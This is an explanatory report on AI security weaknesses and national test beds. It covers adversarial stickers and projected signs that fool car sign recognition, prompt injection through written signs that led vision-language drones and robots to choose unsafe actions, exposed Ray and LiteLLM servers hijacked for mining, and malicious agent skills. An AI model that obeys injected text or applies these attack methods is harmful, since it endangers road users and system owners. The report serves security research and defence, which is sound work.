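# Security weaknesses in AI systems and the case for national AI test beds

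## Why AI systems have security weaknesses, and what a test bed is

AI security is the study of how people can deliberately make artificial intelligence systems fail, leak information or work for someone other than their owner, and of how to prevent it. Such attacks are older than chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) points out that people have been slipping past automated spam filters for decades. Software that learns from data has since spread into far more products, and developers built much of it without thinking about attackers.

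Jason Matheny made that complaint at an intelligence conference in September 2019. He had directed IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, before founding the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He described many current AI techniques as built "without intelligent adversaries in mind" and "sort of innocent" (C4ISRNET, 2019). An attacker could alter a picture of a tank so that a classifier labelled it a school bus or a porpoise. He said organisations were still retrofitting ordinary computer systems to protect against weaknesses from the 1980s or earlier. AI would need the same retrofitting, he warned, at a cost of billions, unless developers built security in from the start. He estimated that less than 1% of AI research and development money went to security.

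Newer figures count papers rather than money. Musser and colleagues cited counts that put research on attacks and defences below 1% of academic AI research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. Safety papers of all kinds rose from 0.3% to 8.3% of the total. The two topics nearest to security, resistance to attack and red-teaming (attacking a system with its owner's permission), accounted for 584 papers, about 1% over the whole period. That is probably an undercount, because papers on reliability were classed separately and security researchers have their own conferences. *Literature Landscape of Government, Academic, and Industry Efforts* (Oh, Chin and colleagues, 2026) counted more broadly and found that 16.8% of 54,628 AI papers from 2021 to 2025 dealt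 with any aspect of trustworthiness, reliability or security. Attention has grown a good deal since Matheny spoke, but his 1% still looks about right for security in the narrow sense, at least as an average over 2019 to 2026.

### Models, systems and the ways to attack them

A *model* is the set of numbers that a computer learns in training. An *AI system* is the model together with the software, sensors, data and permissions around it. An attacker can target either. A *vulnerability* is a condition or behaviour that lets someone break a system's security rules, including rules that nobody wrote down. Unwritten rules matter a lot in AI. For example, no specification for an image classifier includes a rule that altering a few pixels must not make it label a tank as a porpoise.

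Much of the weakness comes from how models learn. Training starts from examples, such as photographs with the correct labels, and adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the model until the average error over those examples is small. An attacker leaves those numbers unchanged and searches for an input, close to an ordinary one, on which the error is large. Such inputs can exist even when the average error is small. Developers cannot check every input, because there are far more possible photographs than anyone could run through the model.

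The US standards agency, NIST, keeps a taxonomy of attacks that exploit this kind of learning. The table follows the current version, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), except in the last row, which covers ordinary software attacks. AI systems face these too, but *Adversarial Machine Learning* leaves them to existing cybersecurity taxonomies.

| Kind of attack | What the attacker controls | What the attacker gains |
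|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs ("evasion") | The input to a finished model | A wrong answer, such as a stop sign read as a speed limit sign |
| Poisoned training data | Part of the data a model learns from | A model that works badly, errs on chosen inputs or hides a backdoor |
| Extraction of private data | Often only the ability to send queries and read the answers | Facts about the training data, or about the model itself |
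| Prompt injection | Text in a web page, email or file that a language model reads | A model that follows the attacker's text as if it were an instruction |
| Flaws in the surrounding software | A weak server, library or access setting | Stolen data or control of the machine |

A *backdoor*, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular pattern, the *trigger*, appears in the input. A backdoor attack usually takes more effort than the other attacks on models, because the attacker has to reach both the training data and the later inputs. Because attackers can extract training data from a model, Matheny concluded that intelligence agencies need to protect a model trained on classified data as well as they protect the data. As for the last row, *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by the security company Trend Micro, found that more than half of the AI-related entries in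 CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, concern graphics processors and other AI hardware.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a "black-box" attack, they can query the model but, like most outsiders, have little or no other information. In a "white-box" attack, they know everything, from the training data to the model's internal design. Few real attackers know this much, but testers study white-box attacks to learn how well a system and its defences hold up in the worst case.

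### How these flaws differ from ordinary software flaws

Musser and colleagues wrote their report after a workshop that CSET and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center held in July 2022, with people from industry, universities, law and government. They describe four ways that flaws in AI differ from flaws in other software.

Security flaws in AI models arise differently from those in ordinary software. In an ordinary program, somebody can usually trace a flaw to a specific line, such as one that fails to check the password. A model's flaws come from the training data and the training procedure together. The same procedure run on other data may produce other weak points, and developers often cannot predict them before training is over. Programmers protect databases against malicious input by keeping commands and data strictly apart, but Musser and colleagues note that such tactics do not generally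 carry over to AI. A language model takes in its instructions and the document it is supposed to summarise as one run of text.

Flaws in a model can also be harder to repair than ordinary software bugs. A software company that learns of a bug writes a patch, but the owner of a model may have to retrain it, which can be very expensive, make the model worse at its normal work and open new security holes. Sometimes no repair exists. Musser and colleagues give the example of the functions that shrink images before a model processes them. The default functions in most machine learning libraries allow an attack in which a picture looks like one thing at full size and is read by the model as another. Safer functions are available, but a model trained on images processed one way does not easily switch to another, so a choice made quickly at the start of a project may be very hard to reverse at the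 end. Flaws in the rest of the system are often easier to fix, and a filter on the inputs may be enough.

Owners will therefore often keep running a system with a known weakness and try to limit the damage, as administrators of ordinary software do when a patch is too much trouble. Workshop participants could not agree on what this means for disclosure. Researchers who find a bug normally keep it quiet for a while so that the maker can prepare a patch. One participant argued that flaws without a patch should be kept more secret, since publishing them only helps attackers. Another argued that if no patch is coming, keeping quiet serves no purpose, and users need to know so that they can protect themselves. Both arguments seem sound, and the right choice for a given product probably depends on whether its users can act on a warning.

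AI flaws also vary between versions of a model. Some companies constantly retrain their models on new data, and others put slightly different versions on many devices. An attack or defence that works on one version may fail on another.

Finally, people disagree about what a flaw is. Sunglasses can make it harder for a face recognition system to identify someone, but the wearer may be trying to evade the system or just shielding their eyes from the sun. The CVE catalogue generally lets the owner of a product define what counts as a vulnerability in it, but the owner of an AI system can be hard to identify because one company may have trained the underlying model, a second adapted it and a third patented the training method.

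Even so, workshop participants thought the existing catalogues and procedures for handling flaws were broad enough for many AI cases, provided that security staff learn some machine learning, and they were not convinced that AI needs separate ones. On its page *AI Research*, updated in August 2026, NIST notes that some risks of AI systems are the same as those of any software, but that existing frameworks cannot fully deal with altered inputs, data extraction and other attacks on machine learning. Evidence of real attacks has also grown since the workshop. In September 2022, Musser and colleagues could find only one case in the best-known collection of AI attacks, the poisoning of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, in which real attackers had used a method from the research literature. By 2025, Vassilev and colleagues were describing attacks under real-world conditions that had grown steadily in sophistication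 and effect. They add that widely used learning algorithms come with no proof of security. Developers adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

### Why developers leave the gaps open

Technical difficulties explain only part of the problem, and Musser and colleagues put much of the blame on incentives. Researchers and companies measure progress by small gains in a model's average performance on ordinary inputs. Making a model more secure seldom improves that average and can lower it. It also takes work. One workshop participant estimated that adding a model to a product takes two lines of code, while adding defences can take hundreds. Popular programming libraries offer hundreds of ready-to-use model designs but very few of the common defences. Some companies may even prefer not to look for weaknesses, since they might have to explain any they find.

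Published test results fit this account. In an article on Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, AI News reported that almost every developer of leading models publishes scores on tests of ability, but most entries in the table of safety and responsibility tests were blank. Only one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had results on more than two of the safety and responsibility tests. A company may have run a test without publishing the result, but a blank entry still leaves buyers unable to compare products on security.

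The market partly corrects this on its own. Kraprayoon (2025) argues in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, that companies fix failures that cost them money, such as a chatbot that gives bad customer service or a self-driving car that crashes, and that they need decent security to sell to regulated industries. He expects them to neglect work with no quick return, such as protection against attacks by foreign states, and problems for which nobody is clearly liable, such as harm from interactions among many AI agents (models connected to tools, so that they can act as well as answer). The US government's AI Action Plan of 2025 later called for a research programme on resistance to attack and related problems. The *AI Forge Report* (2026) from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sets out the research challenges,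 which draw on a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies. DARPA leads the work with the National Science Foundation and CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI models (renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026).

Precautions are still uncommon among companies that buy AI. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) questioned a random sample of 2,112 British businesses between August and December 2025. About 31% were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of that group, 24% had security practices to manage the risks of AI, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no such plans. About a third of the group had not finished adopting any AI tool, so they had little to secure yet. But even if every business with such practices was already using AI, only about 35% of users had them.

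In a World Economic Forum (2026) survey, 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier. That is much more encouraging than the British figure, but differences between the samples probably explain most of the gap. The Forum questioned 804 leaders in 92 countries, according to the news aggregator AllMind, and 316 of them were chief information security officers, a post that most small firms do not have. The British sample consisted largely of businesses with fewer than 50 employees, so its figure is the better guide for the ordinary company.

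### What a test bed is

General standards give buyers little help in judging whether a particular product is secure, which is one reason Musser and colleagues recommended that governments provide test beds. A *test bed* is a facility or platform equipped for rigorous and repeatable testing of a technology. A wind tunnel, for example, lets engineers test different wings at the same air speed. NIST is developing a test bed for AI, a software platform called Dioptra. Researchers can use it to study how vulnerable a model is and how well a defence works, and NIST intends it to be shared with people outside the agency.

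Test results are hard to repeat because they can depend heavily on the conditions of the test. Testers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated goal under stated conditions. They need to record which version of the model they attacked, what the attacker knew, how many tries the attacker had and what counted as success. Two laboratories that differ on these points could report 5% and 80% for the same product without either making a mistake.

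People loosely use several other terms to mean a test bed. One is *benchmark*, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. AILuminate, one of the safety benchmarks covered in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), gives a chatbot hazardous requests and grades the answers. Testers can run a benchmark on a test bed or on a laptop. Developers who know the questions can tune a model to them. A benchmark also tends to measure the model alone, without the software and permissions that an attacker would encounter in a real product.

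In a *red team* exercise, people or programs attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A common form is the penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a company's network. In the British survey, 13% of businesses had carried one out in the previous year. Red teams look for any way in, so they are good at finding unexpected weaknesses. Their results are a poor basis for comparing products, however, because two teams rarely try the same things.

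A *cyber range*, such as the US Defense Department's National Cyber Range, is a replica of a computer network, cut off from the real one, where people practise attack and defence. The same equipment could serve as a test bed, but exercises on a range are often meant to train or assess people rather than measure a product.

A *regulatory sandbox* is a legal arrangement in which companies try out a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. The British government has been consulting on an economy-wide sandbox for AI, a "growth lab", which ICAEW's *How to manage cyber and AI risk* describes as a place to test new products against current regulation. A sandbox need not contain test equipment, and a company could settle its legal questions in one without anyone having tried to attack its product.

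## Altered road signs: laboratory attacks and commercial cars

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. A stop sign with a few stickers on it can be one. Many new cars have traffic-sign recognition, which uses a camera behind the windscreen and a model to detect signs, usually to display them to the driver. Researchers have tried similar attacks on models on their own and on whole cars, and the results have often differed widely.

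### Why tiny changes can flip a classifier

A linear classifier, the simplest kind, multiplies each input number by a fixed weight, adds up the results to get a score, and checks whether the score is above zero. A grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels gives it 10,000 inputs, each a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). In this hypothetical example, the weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative, any score above zero means "stop sign", and a certain picture of a stop sign scores 0.5.

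An attacker who knows the weights can darken every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brighten every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount, and hardly anyone would notice. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0001 on average, but together the 10,000 changes lower it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0. The score is now −0.5, so the classifier no longer reports a stop sign. If the attacker had brightened or darkened each pixel at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the score would typically have shifted by about √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01, a hundred times less. A developer who tests a classifier with random noise may therefore see almost no effect and wrongly conclude that small changes are harmless.

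Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed this explanation and argued that it also covers deep neural networks. Each of a deep network's many layers takes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a function with a bend in it, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Between bends, the network behaves exactly like a linear classifier, so the calculation above would apply unchanged if there were no bends between the original picture and the altered one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that there are bends between them, and more in the direction of the attack than in a random direction.

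The contrast between coordinated and random changes also holds for deep networks, because they too have many inputs and an attacker who knows the weights can compute which way to nudge each one. But the effect of each change depends on the others, so nobody can calculate the shift from the average weight, and attackers usually search step by step instead.

### Stickers on a stop sign

A 1% change in brightness works on a digital file, but a camera on a moving car might not record it. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, looked instead for alterations that people would see and ignore, such as graffiti. Their program searched for a pattern that would make a classifier read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The pattern had to work on average over many pictures of signs from different distances and angles and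 in different light. It could cover only the sign, and the program avoided colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

This was a white-box attack on two classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves. The first was trained on 17 common types of American sign and classified 91% of ordinary test pictures correctly. The second was trained on German signs, with American stop signs replacing the German ones, and classified 95.7% correctly.

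The team photographed each altered stop sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. A full-size poster of a subtly altered sign and a set of black and white stickers on a real sign each misled the first classifier from all 15 positions. Stickers shaped like graffiti lettering worked from 10. Against the second classifier, black and white stickers worked from 12 positions, this time with the aim of making the stop sign register as a speed limit of 80. The researchers then filmed the signs with a smartphone on a car approaching at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. The black and white stickers succeeded in 84.8% of those frames against the first classifier and 87.5% against the second.

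These rates are high, but no car had to react to the signs. The researchers also cropped each picture by hand to show the sign neatly. When they cropped roughly at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the average success rate fell to 70% for the first classifier and 60% for the second, although the classifiers still gave some wrong answer 90% and 100% of the time. A car has nobody to crop its pictures, so it needs a *detector*, a model that finds signs in a full street scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the attack did not carry over to ordinary detectors. Eykholt and colleagues soon improved their method so that it worked against one of them.

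### The first production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The altered speed limit signs consistently misled a car in real driving conditions, although the researchers had no access to the internals of the car's model.

The security company McAfee got a car to act on a false reading. Its researchers put four stickers on a 35 mph sign, and two 2016 Teslas with a Mobileye camera read it as 85. They then reduced the stickers to a single strip of black tape about two inches long, and the camera still read 85. McAfee's own laboratory classifier had been much harder to mislead. The driver of these Teslas could set the cruise control to the speed limit the camera had read. When the driver did so, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the testers braked well before it reached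 that speed.

A 2020 car with Mobileye's newest camera did not misread the sign, though McAfee called its testing of that car very limited. The industry replied that autonomous cars will supplement cameras with other data, such as crowd-sourced maps (Claims Journal, *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test*, 2020). Such data should help with permanent signs, but probably less with temporary ones at roadworks.

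Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel used light instead of stickers. Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above* describes how their drone projected a fake speed limit sign onto a building as a Renault with a Mobileye device drove past. The device notified the driver that the limit had risen from 30 to 90 km/h. It did not control the steering, brakes or accelerator, so an attentive driver could ignore the false limit.

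### Published attacks on four commercial cars

Each of these demonstrations covered only one or two vehicles, so they did not show how common the weakness was. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published attacks on four recent cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a study for the 2025 NDSS security conference. The cars came from a list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the researchers do not say which four they tested or which result belongs to which car.

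Wang's team picked three attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the detector. One was the improved version of the stop-sign method, and the others dated from 2019 and 2022. These were the only hiding attacks that had already worked on physical signs against models other than the one their inventors had designed them on. An outsider does not know the model inside a car, so they have to design the stickers on a publicly available model and hope the stickers also work on the car's. Wang's team used two public detectors for this. They also had to rebuild all three attacks, with advice from the inventors, because nobody had released the code.

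The team ran the tests on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons and at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph signs, giving five pairings of car and sign. With three attacks and two public detectors, there were 30 combinations, and the team tested each one three times.

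| Car | Sign | Does the car remember a sign that has vanished? | Attacks that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Only 2 of the 30 combinations worked, or 6.7%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against models that the attacks were not designed on. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, even though its inventors had shown it working on a commercial vehicle. The two attacks that succeeded had published rates of 18.9% and 46.1%. Both worked against the same car's stop-sign recognition in all three runs. An attack's success rate against a model can therefore greatly overstate or understate its success against a particular car.

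An attack that works 30% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing all three runs, so some of the attacks that scored zero may still have a modest success rate. Wang and colleagues reply that each run contains many chances for the car to detect the sign. They also estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That estimate seems high, since they counted every car sold by all five brands, one of which they did not test.

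### How a car's memory changes the result

While looking for the cause of the failures, the researchers parked each of the four cars, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, took the sign away, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars kept the sign in memory and behaved as if it were still there until they passed its position. Ordinary tracking software typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds.

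To hide a sign from a car with such a memory, an attacker has to succeed at every moment of the approach, because the car will remember the sign after one correct detection, whereas planting a fake sign takes only one success. If the approach consists of *m* moments, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and an attack works independently at each moment with probability *x*, the chance of hiding a real sign is *x*ᵐ and the chance of planting a fake one is 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ. For *x* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, these are 3% and 97%. A paper that averaged over the frames of a video would report 50% for both.

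Wang and colleagues recalculated older results in this way. The average success rate of the improved stop-sign method dropped from 56.8% to 6.6%, even against a model that the attacker knows completely. For the 2019 method, they estimated success rates of 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for planting one on unfamiliar models. The formulas assume that moments are independent of each other. In practice, stickers that work at 20 metres probably also work at 18, so the real gap between hiding and planting is likely to be smaller.

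Memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed on real cars. Car 1 does not remember stop signs but resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the only car that missed any stop signs, Car 2, does remember them. The researchers describe memory as one possible major factor and do not identify the others, because they could not examine the cars' internal workings. They informed all four manufacturers of the results.

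Later work gives some support to the prediction that planting fake signs is easier than hiding real ones. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make pictures that resemble logos or street art but that a detector identifies as road signs. They drove two commercial cars past the pictures, ten times in each set-up, and cleared the car's memory between runs. In 97% of the runs, the dashboard or central screen showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" sign that was not there. When the team showed the pictures to 121 people, 21% thought they saw a real sign. In a simulator, a fake stop sign made the car stop in all ten trials, but with the commercial cars the researchers recorded only what appeared on the display. The attack and the cars differ from those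 in the earlier study, so the gap between 97% and 6.7% does not reliably measure how much easier it is to plant a sign than to hide one.

Black and white stripes can also make vehicles and robots misjudge the distance to an obstacle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026).

### Machines that read signs as instructions

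Some experimental drones, robots and driving systems now use a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts pictures, to decide what to do. Developers hope that such models will cope better with situations missing from the training data. Because these models can also read, an attacker can try to give them written commands. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) wrote commands on signs and placed them in the machine's view. This is prompt injection, the same kind of attack that is made through documents and email.

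The researchers used one language model to propose wordings for the signs, tried them on the target model and then adjusted the colours. They tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5, both now old. The table shows how often the model chose what the attacker wanted. For the first three tasks, the researchers designed the signs without using the test pictures.

| Task and attacker's aim | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
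|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone picks the unsafe roof for an emergency landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone follows the wrong car in a police search | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving system makes the wrong move | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small robot car drives at an obstacle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small robot car drives at an obstacle, sign to the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

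The sign's effect is the difference between the columns with and without it. In the driving task, InternVL gave the attacker's answer a third of the time with no sign in view, and the sign raised that by only about 18 percentage points. The robot-car figures come from photographs of printed signs in various positions and lighting, and count the model's commands rather than collisions.

Burbano and colleagues also ran the drone task in a flight simulator, with the model choosing where the drone went. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed on a debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign reading "Safe to land". In one of the robot-car tests, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision, then cited the sign as evidence that doing so was safe.

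The signs do not always work. In one scene, the driving system stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to proceed, and failed only after the researchers changed the sign's colours. They also assumed that the attacker knows the operator's instructions to the model and can practise on it, which would be harder with a commercial vehicle. None of the systems in the table was a commercial car. Still, the weakness is widespread among vision-language models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, cites a test of 99 such models in which misleading text in the picture lowered accuracy by 26% on average.

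Attacks can cause harmful delays as well as wrong answers. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text that delays a robot by making its model reason at needless length. *ReasonBreak* (2026) corrupted the text input of driving models in a simulator where each decision changed what the model saw next. Some attacks caused collisions or sent the car off the road. Others diverted a car that was already driving badly, so that it avoided one accident but sometimes had another. The size of the model's initial error did not reliably predict the danger, so testing a vehicle's safety requires letting it drive.

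A vehicle cannot ignore all writing, because road workers hold up signs that it needs to obey. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the model has to check whether an instruction makes sense given the vehicle's location and task, which is much harder than filtering text.

### Use on public roads

There appears to be no documented case of anyone maliciously using an adversarial sign on a public road. McAfee described its attack as "highly academic at this time", and the later studies report only experiments by researchers. Some cases may have gone unnoticed, since a car that missed a stop sign because of stickers would look much like one that missed it for an ordinary reason. But an attacker also has easier options, such as stealing or covering a stop sign, which works on human drivers too.

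People who interfere with driverless cars have used cruder methods. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, reports that a man in Denver has stopped dozens of Waymo's driverless taxis by pulling up in front of them and setting out traffic cones, which the cars treat as marking a no-go zone. The cars recognised the cones correctly, so a more accurate model would not have prevented the stops. The man also threw eggs at Waymo cars on seven occasions in October 2026. The company put its total losses at roughly $2,000, and the district attorney's office did not press charges because it found no damage.

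## AI software built for trusted users and put on the open internet

Researchers have carried out most of the attacks on road signs. Criminals have been more interested in the computers that train and run models, which are expensive and often hold passwords and private data. In the best-documented break-ins, the software on these computers would run any program a stranger sent it, so the attackers did not have to trick a model.

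### Ray's missing login

The company Anyscale develops Ray, free software that splits a large computing job, such as training a model, across a group of machines called a *cluster*. Developers send jobs to the cluster through a job interface that accepts any program. According to the *Security* page of Ray's documentation, Ray does not distinguish between an experiment and the installation of malicious software. Until November 2025 the interface had no login, so anyone who could connect to it could run any program on the whole cluster.

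Anyscale designed Ray for closed networks, where only trusted people can reach the machines. In late 2023, outside researchers reported five flaws in Ray, and Anyscale fixed four. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was the missing login. Anyscale argued in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that this was neither a vulnerability nor a bug, because Ray is designed to run code for anyone who can reach its interface. In its view, the barrier belongs around the cluster, for example in a firewall. Anyscale also feared that users would trust a login too much and neglect network security, but it promised to add one later as a second line of defence.

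The CVE catalogue marks the entry as "disputed", which records the disagreement without settling it. *CVE-2023-48022*, the entry's page in OSV, Google's database of flaws in open-source software, gives a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 alongside Anyscale's view that the report is irrelevant. Many companies use scanning programs that compare their software with the catalogue, but Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* pointed out that many scanners ignore disputed entries. OSV did not contain the entry at the time. A security team could therefore run all its usual checks without learning about the missing login.

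Anyscale's argument is coherent, but it depends on users keeping Ray on a closed network, and some of the instructions they followed told them to do the opposite. According to Oligo Security, Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing servers, encouraged people to expose Ray's dashboard, the web page that also hosts the job interface. Many ready-made configurations on the code-sharing site GitHub also exposed the dashboard by default. The AI specialists who installed Ray were often not security specialists, and some industry experts Oligo consulted had never heard of the job interface.

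### The first attacks

Oligo Security reported in March 2024 that attackers had been taking over exposed Ray clusters for about seven months, in a campaign it called ShadowRay. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public record of hacking campaigns, lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the targeted sectors. The start date is less certain because Oligo inferred it from an internet address that had been accepting connections since September 2023. The first malicious program it noticed dated from February 2024.

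The attackers mainly wanted computing power, which they used to mine cryptocurrency. They also copied files of scrambled passwords. They could reach database passwords, keys to cloud accounts, and access tokens for OpenAI, the messaging service Slack and the payment company Stripe. Oligo Security said an intruder could also have tampered with a model during training, or used a stolen token to replace a company's published model with an altered one, but it gave no example of anyone doing either.

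The scale of the damage is hard to determine. The company wrote of thousands of compromised servers and hundreds of compromised clusters. These figures are consistent if each cluster had several machines. Anyscale told TechTarget that it had received no reports of exploitation. The estimate of almost a billion dollars was for the value of machines that might have been compromised, not for the victims' losses. It seems to be based on cloud rental prices, which reached $858,480 a year for the most expensive machines, so about 1,200 of those would be enough to produce the total.

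### The second campaign

Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, described a different group of attackers. Their colleagues at Oligo noticed the group in early November 2025, but it may have been active since September 2024. The attackers used Ray much as its owners do. To find exposed clusters, they sent a small test job to addresses all over the internet, and any cluster that ran the job contacted them. They then used Ray's own scheduling to put a mining program on every machine in the cluster. They limited the program to about 60% of the processing power so that the owner would be slower to notice. They also used captured clusters to search for more victims. Several gangs competed for the same machines and shut down each other's miners. Comments in the attack code suggest that a language model wrote some of it.

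One captured cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. The attackers stole the password to a company's production database. On another server, they had access to 240 gigabytes of source code, models and data. Removing their accounts did little to stop them. GitLab, which hosted their code, closed their account on 5 November. They moved to GitHub, which blocked them on 17 November, and they were back with a new account within two hours.

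Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet at more than 230,000, based on data from Shodan, a search engine that probes internet addresses and records the responses. They compared this with "the few thousand" of early 2024, but according to a caption in the same article, the rise was tenfold, which would mean a starting point above 20,000. The number clearly grew, but the size of the increase is unclear. The researchers had confirmed only "a portion" of the servers as vulnerable or already compromised. Some of the others were honeypots, which are decoys set up to watch attackers.

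### A login, two years later

Anyscale announced a login three days after that article appeared. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) explains that every machine and user in a cluster shares a secret token, and Ray drops any request without it. The post called this protection "opt-out", but users had to switch it on. The security company VulnCheck registered a new CVE entry for leaving authentication off by default. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the CVE programme withdrew the entry within a week because the setting was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model and the entry conflicted with the earlier, disputed one.

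Relying on a trusted network also left developers' own laptops exposed. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) describes a flaw that let a malicious web page reach a copy of Ray through the developer's browser and run commands on the laptop. The developer only had to visit the page or see a malicious advertisement. Ray had a check against such requests, but attackers could get around it in Firefox and Safari. Anyscale fixed the flaw in November 2025. In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit and gave civilian federal agencies three days to deal with it. The token would have stopped this attack too, since a malicious page cannot read or guess it. The attack weakens Anyscale's original case against a login, because an office firewall does not block a web page that an employee opens.

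According to Ray's newer documentation, version 2.59 turns the login on by default for clusters on a single machine, and version 2.61 does so for all clusters. Clusters running older versions stay unprotected until their owners upgrade or turn the login on.

LMCache, which stores a language model's intermediate results so that the model does not have to compute them again, has the same weakness. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported in October that anyone could run code on one type of LMCache server without logging in if its owner had given it an address that outsiders could reach. No fix existed at the time.

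### OpenClaw and its add-ons

OpenClaw, a personal agent that spread in early 2026, brought a similar problem to individuals. Such an agent is useful because its owner gives it access to things like files, email and online accounts. Owners can extend OpenClaw with "skills" downloaded from ClawHub, an online marketplace. A malicious skill could give its author access to whatever the agent can reach, without the author having to break into the computer.

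In February 2026, the security company Koi checked the marketplace and found 824 malicious skills among about 10,700, or one in 13, according to a comment that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, sent to NIST (*Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, 2026). The skills looked harmless but secretly gave their makers access to everything the agent could interact with. Koi's own article, dated 1 February, has 341 in its title, so the higher figure probably comes from a later check. Neither figure measures how many people were harmed, since some of the skills may have had thousands of downloads and others none.

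App stores and browser extension stores have had the same problem for years, and the usual remedies apply. The marketplace can inspect skills before publishing them, and users can limit what each skill may do. Limits are harder to set for an agent, because people want it to handle tasks they did not foresee. FDD argues that most agent failures happen because someone gave the agent authority it should never have had. It recommends starting with the worst thing the agent could do and making that impossible. It also wants US government buyers to require "least agency", the principle that an agent gets only as much autonomy as its task needs. An agent that can read a calendar but cannot send messages or money is much less useful to someone who writes a malicious skill.

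### What a scan of the internet can show

The count of Ray servers shows only that something resembling Ray answered at each address. A September 2026 scan by the security company Wiz also checked whether outsiders could get in. It covered 3,074 internet-exposed LiteLLM gateways, programs that pass a company's requests to various AI models and store the keys to its accounts with the model providers. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports that 294 of them accepted an example administrator key, which their owners had apparently never replaced with a secret one. This access exposed the stored keys and, in Wiz's tests, opened a way into cloud accounts.

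This is much better evidence of weakness than a count of servers that respond. Attackers do target such gateways. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, a Microsoft analysis (Gund and Maniath, 2026), describes intruders who exploited LiteLLM gateways, collected passwords and keys, and mined cryptocurrency.

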